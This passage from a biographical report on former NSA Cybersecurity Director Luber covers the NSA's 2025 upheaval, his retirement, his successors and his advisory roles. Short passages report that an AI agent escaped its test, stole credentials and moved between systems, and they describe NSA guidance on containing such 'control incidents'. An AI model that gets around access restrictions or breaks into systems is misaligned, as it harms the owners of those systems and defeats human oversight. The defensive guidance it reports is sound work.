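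Speed like this affects some of the advice Luber gave as director. He had urged organizations to keep months of network records and study them closely, which suits a patient intruder like Volt Typhoon. Those records are much less help against an attack that is over in minutes, except for working out afterwards what happened. His case for zero trust holds up better, because barriers between parts of a network slow down any intruder, human or not, and don't depend on someone noticing in time. The Hugging Face agent had stolen credentials and moved between connected systems, as human hackers do, and several of the specialists Nextgov/FCW interviewed thought the established defenses were still the right ones.

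The American government's own use of AI for hacking has also advanced since Luber left. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) describes the command testing different degrees of human oversight, with fully autonomous deployment ruled out. Just Security noted reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping NSA use Mythos, one of the company's most powerful models, in offensive operations. Luber had worked for years on both the hacking and defensive sides of the agency, but his reported remarks on AI were all from a defender's perspective.

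He also didn't discuss alignment, AI regulation or the danger of people losing control of AI systems, either in the two statements from 2024 or in his reported comments at Black Hat. The omission is most noticeable at Black Hat, where the main topic was an AI system that had escaped from its test, but Nextgov reported only a small part of what he said there. These remarks aren't enough to show what he thinks about any of the three.

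### From AI security to "super intelligence"

The center itself took up the problem of control in 2026. It worked with NIST, CISA and others to produce guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, which NSA (2026) announced on 20 October. The guidance contains ten practices for detecting, containing and reporting "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. NSA's examples include getting around restrictions on network access and finding and exploiting flaws to break into other systems, both of which the Hugging Face agent had done.

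The April 2024 guidance dealt with a different kind of threat. The agencies wanted a sandbox and close monitoring then mainly to limit the damage an attacker could do after getting into an AI system. The new guidance covers cases where there may be no attacker and the organization has to contain its own AI. NSA listed incident response among its future topics in 2024, but gave no sign that it had incidents like these in mind.

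By the time of this announcement, NSA had renamed the center the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA now uses "super intelligence", or SI, much as it used "AI" before, for systems that organizations already build and test, although "superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. NSA still lists the center as part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, as it did in Luber's time.

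## Why did he leave in 2025, and what came next?

Luber retired at the end of May 2025, after 14 months as Cybersecurity Director. By then the Trump administration was cutting NSA's staff and had fired the agency's head. People who knew of his decision told reporters that it was an ordinary retirement. Luber is not known to have explained it publicly, so it's uncertain how much the cuts and the firing affected his timing.

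### The upheaval at NSA

On 3 February 2025, everyone at NSA received the administration's "Fork in the Road" offer, which let federal employees resign and keep their pay and benefits until the end of September. According to The Record's *NSA employees offered deferred resignation, early retirement*, a second message gave NSA staff until 6 February to decide. The government had at first exempted national security organizations from the program. Staff at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence got similar letters that week, and Michigan Public's *Trump offers deferred resignation to national security and intelligence workers* (2025) describes panic among national security professionals about the experience their agencies might lose.

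NSA employees could also apply for early retirement. The agency could refuse either request on national security grounds, but the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was pressing agencies to approve as many requests as they could and report the numbers every week. The Record later reported that NSA's target was to cut its civilian staff by 8 percent.

The cuts went against one of Luber's main causes, getting people to join NSA young and stay. At a Billington summit for state and local governments earlier in 2025, he was still describing how the agency develops its people throughout their careers.

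On 3 April, President Trump fired General Haugh, who was little more than a year into a job that traditionally lasts three. Wendy Noble, NSA's deputy director, lost her post the same day and moved to a job at the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated* reports that the Pentagon gave no reason. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who had reportedly met the president that week, claimed credit. The Record's *Haugh fired from leadership of NSA, Cyber Command* reports that she objected to Haugh because he had been picked by General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs whom Trump had accused of treason. Haugh denied Loomer's accusations in a television interview that fall, according to DefenseScoop.

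Lieutenant General William Hartman, the second-in-command at Cyber Command, took over both organizations in an acting capacity. Sheila Thomas, NSA's executive director, replaced Noble.

Luber was due to give the annual "State of the Hack" talk at the RSA Conference, where he had appeared with Joyce the year before. On 8 April, five days after Haugh's firing, conference notices showed that he would no longer speak. Morgan Adamski, who by then held Luber's old post as executive director of Cyber Command, was also off the program. A person familiar with the matter, cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Top NSA, Cyber Command officials pulled from premier cybersecurity conference* (2025), said organizers had heard that the reason was a limit on non-essential travel. Nextgov/FCW found no sign that either official had lost their job.

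Other senior cyber officials in the administration went to San Francisco for the conference in late April, but Axios' *Trump administration turns out in SF* (2025) describes both NSA and Cyber Command as absent. The cancellation therefore looks like a decision about the two organizations and is little evidence of Luber's own standing.

His directorate kept publishing in the meantime. In April it issued an advisory with other American agencies and foreign partners on "fast flux", a technique in which hackers keep changing the internet addresses behind a domain name so that defenders can't easily block them. The guidance on AI data followed in May.

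### What is known about his reasons

The Record was the first to report Luber's retirement, in mid-May. It cited three people who knew of his decision and gave his last day as 30 May. NSA declined to comment to The Record. Jamison wrote about the retirement on 16 May.

The Record's sources said Luber was retiring "through traditional means" and wasn't using the early retirement offer. The outlet first described his decision incorrectly and corrected the story later that day, so accounts based on the first version may have this wrong.

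The correction settles how Luber left, but it doesn't explain why he left when he did. People eligible to retire can usually choose when, and a few bad months at work may prompt them to go. Even if he turned down the administration's offer, he may have left sooner than he would have in a calmer year.

Nextgov/FCW's *NSA cyber chief to retire at end of month, people familiar say* has the only evidence about his earlier plans. One of its two sources said there had been "rumblings for some time" that he was considering retirement. The source was anonymous, seems to have been passing on what others were saying, and didn't say when the rumblings began. They would be good evidence that he had planned to leave anyway if they began in 2024, but much weaker evidence if they began in February 2025.

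Luber's 38 years of service also make an ordinary retirement plausible. Joyce had left after more than 34 years at NSA, and George Barnes, the agency's deputy director from 2017 to 2023, told the podcast KBKast (2026) that he had retired after 36 and a half.

One of The Record's sources said that Luber's deputy and the directorate's chief operating officer were leaving as well. Organizations rarely lose their three top managers at about the same time, and the administration was then encouraging people to leave. But The Record didn't name the other two or say whether they had accepted an offer, so their departures are weak evidence of his motives. Both outlets presented his retirement as part of a wider upheaval at the agency, though neither had a source who said the upheaval caused it.

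The best-supported explanation for Luber's departure is that he had been thinking about retirement and retired in the normal way, though the events of that spring may have affected the date. There is no public evidence that anyone forced him out.

When Luber joined the advisory board of the defense contractor Core4ce that September, he spoke of the "privilege" of leading cybersecurity operations at NSA and of continuing the mission, but he didn't say why he had left. His later professional biographies don't include a reason either.

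When the news broke, Barnes told The Record that Luber was a "competent, caring, communicative, and all around great leader". Barnes was in a good position to judge, because he had been one of NSA's top two officials while Luber was head of NSA Colorado and then deputy director of cybersecurity. But he was also paying tribute to a departing former colleague, and by then he worked in the cybersecurity business, at the incubation firm Red Cell. He didn't mention any particular decision or result in the tribute.

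### A year without a permanent successor

NSA took about a year to replace him. Greg Smithberger, who had been the agency's senior official in Britain, was the directorate's acting head until he retired at the end of January 2026. David Imbordino, then the deputy chief, succeeded Smithberger as acting head, according to The Record's *NSA cyber directorate gets new acting leadership*.

Imbordino got the job permanently that spring. The Record reported the news on 2 June (Smith, 2026), and Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026) confirmed it through two former officials. NSA declined to comment to The Record, but INSA, the intelligence trade association, lists him in its biography *David Imbordino* as both director of the directorate and Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems, the two titles Luber had held.

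The delay probably had more to do with vacancies higher up than with the directorate. Hartman remained NSA's acting head until 20 March 2026, according to NSA's *LTG William J. Hartman, USA*. The administration picked Joe Francescon, a former NSA analyst, as deputy director, then dropped him in December 2025. Tim Kosiba, another former NSA official, took that job in January, and the Senate confirmed General Joshua Rudd as head of NSA and Cyber Command in March. Imbordino's permanent appointment followed less than three months later.

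The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts* calls this period one of the more chaotic in NSA's history and says that thousands of career staff left. Even so, the agency chose people with backgrounds much like Luber's to run the directorate. Imbordino is the third permanent director in a row with experience in Tailored Access Operations, NSA's hacking unit. He started there in 2001, Joyce had led the unit, and Luber had run its operations center. In 2020 Imbordino and Hartman led the joint NSA and Cyber Command group that protected the presidential election from foreign interference. Imbordino's deputy, Holly Baroody, is a former executive director of Cyber Command, as Luber was.

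The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center also got a new chief, Bruce Jones, a longtime NSA technical and operational leader. In May 2026 Darren Turner, NSA's executive director, said the center was working with 1,900 private organizations. NSA had counted just over 1,300 industry partners in fiscal 2024, so the network Luber promoted apparently kept growing while its parent directorate had no permanent head. Turner's number doesn't measure how much useful information the center and those organizations exchanged.

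The directorate may not last much longer. In September 2026 Rudd told staff that NSA would replace its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the main purpose was to get intelligence to the battlefield faster and that the centers should be fully working by January.

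Cybersecurity will therefore keep its own organization and chief, but AI will have a separate organization. Under Luber, the AI Security Center was a small part of his directorate. Matishak's sources didn't know where the Collaboration Center, which contains the AI Security Center, would go, but they expected Tailored Access Operations to move under global intelligence. The 2019 directorate was meant to give the people defending American networks better access to knowledge of foreign hackers, and it isn't yet clear how the new structure will do that.

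NSA has a mixed record with changes on this scale. NSA21, a reorganization about ten years earlier, tried to merge the agency's offensive and defensive sides, and many current and former officials consider it a failure. Another reorganization, EVO25, began around the start of Trump's second term, during Luber's last months as Cybersecurity Director. Many saw it as an attempt to head off a DOGE plan, and NSA eventually abandoned EVO25.

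### Advising and speaking

Luber began a second career as a speaker within three months of leaving. Leading Authorities, a speakers bureau that represents him exclusively, offered him for keynotes on cyber threats in a biography dated 26 August 2025, with Volt Typhoon as one of his case studies. The biography's praise for his "dynamic, insight-rich presentations" is advertising, since the bureau sells his speeches.

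The next day the AI company Anthropic named Luber to its new National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. The other ten members included former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, former CIA deputy director David Cohen, and former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan. According to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, which relies on the company's announcement, the council would help Anthropic find valuable uses for AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. It would also help Anthropic work more closely with government and support industry standards for responsible national security uses.

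Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the council. Reuters described the aim as deepening ties with Washington and allied governments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market. The company already had a product for that market, Claude Gov, a version of its AI that is less likely to refuse requests involving classified material. Any advice Luber has given Anthropic isn't public.

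Core4ce announced on 4 September 2025 that Luber had joined its board of advisors. The company sells cybersecurity and other services, including a threat intelligence platform that draws on data from the dark web, to defense and intelligence agencies. It says the board guides its strategy and strengthens "customer partnerships", and many of those customers are agencies like the ones Luber used to work with. Other members include TJ White, a retired vice admiral who commanded the Navy's cyber forces, and Neill Tipton, a former Pentagon intelligence official. The only account of the appointment is Core4ce's own press release.

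Luber also founded a consulting firm, Luber Cyber LLC, which a speaker page for a 2026 conference places in Mount Airy, Maryland. World Wide Technology, a large technology services company, lists him as a "Chief Advisor." According to its website profile, he has advisory and board roles with several other organizations, including Anthropic, the space-tracking company LeoLabs, Packet Forensics and Billington Cybersecurity, which runs the summits where he often spoke while in office. World Wide Technology is the only source for the last three roles, and it gives no dates, duties or pay for them.

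These ties are relevant to his public comments. The World Wide Technology profile dates from 2026 and describes the Anthropic role as current. The Black Hat panel that August discussed a break-in by an agent from OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, though Luber's reported remarks didn't compare the two companies. Joyce, a fellow panelist, has also advised World Wide Technology, according to Aspen Digital's *Rob Joyce*.
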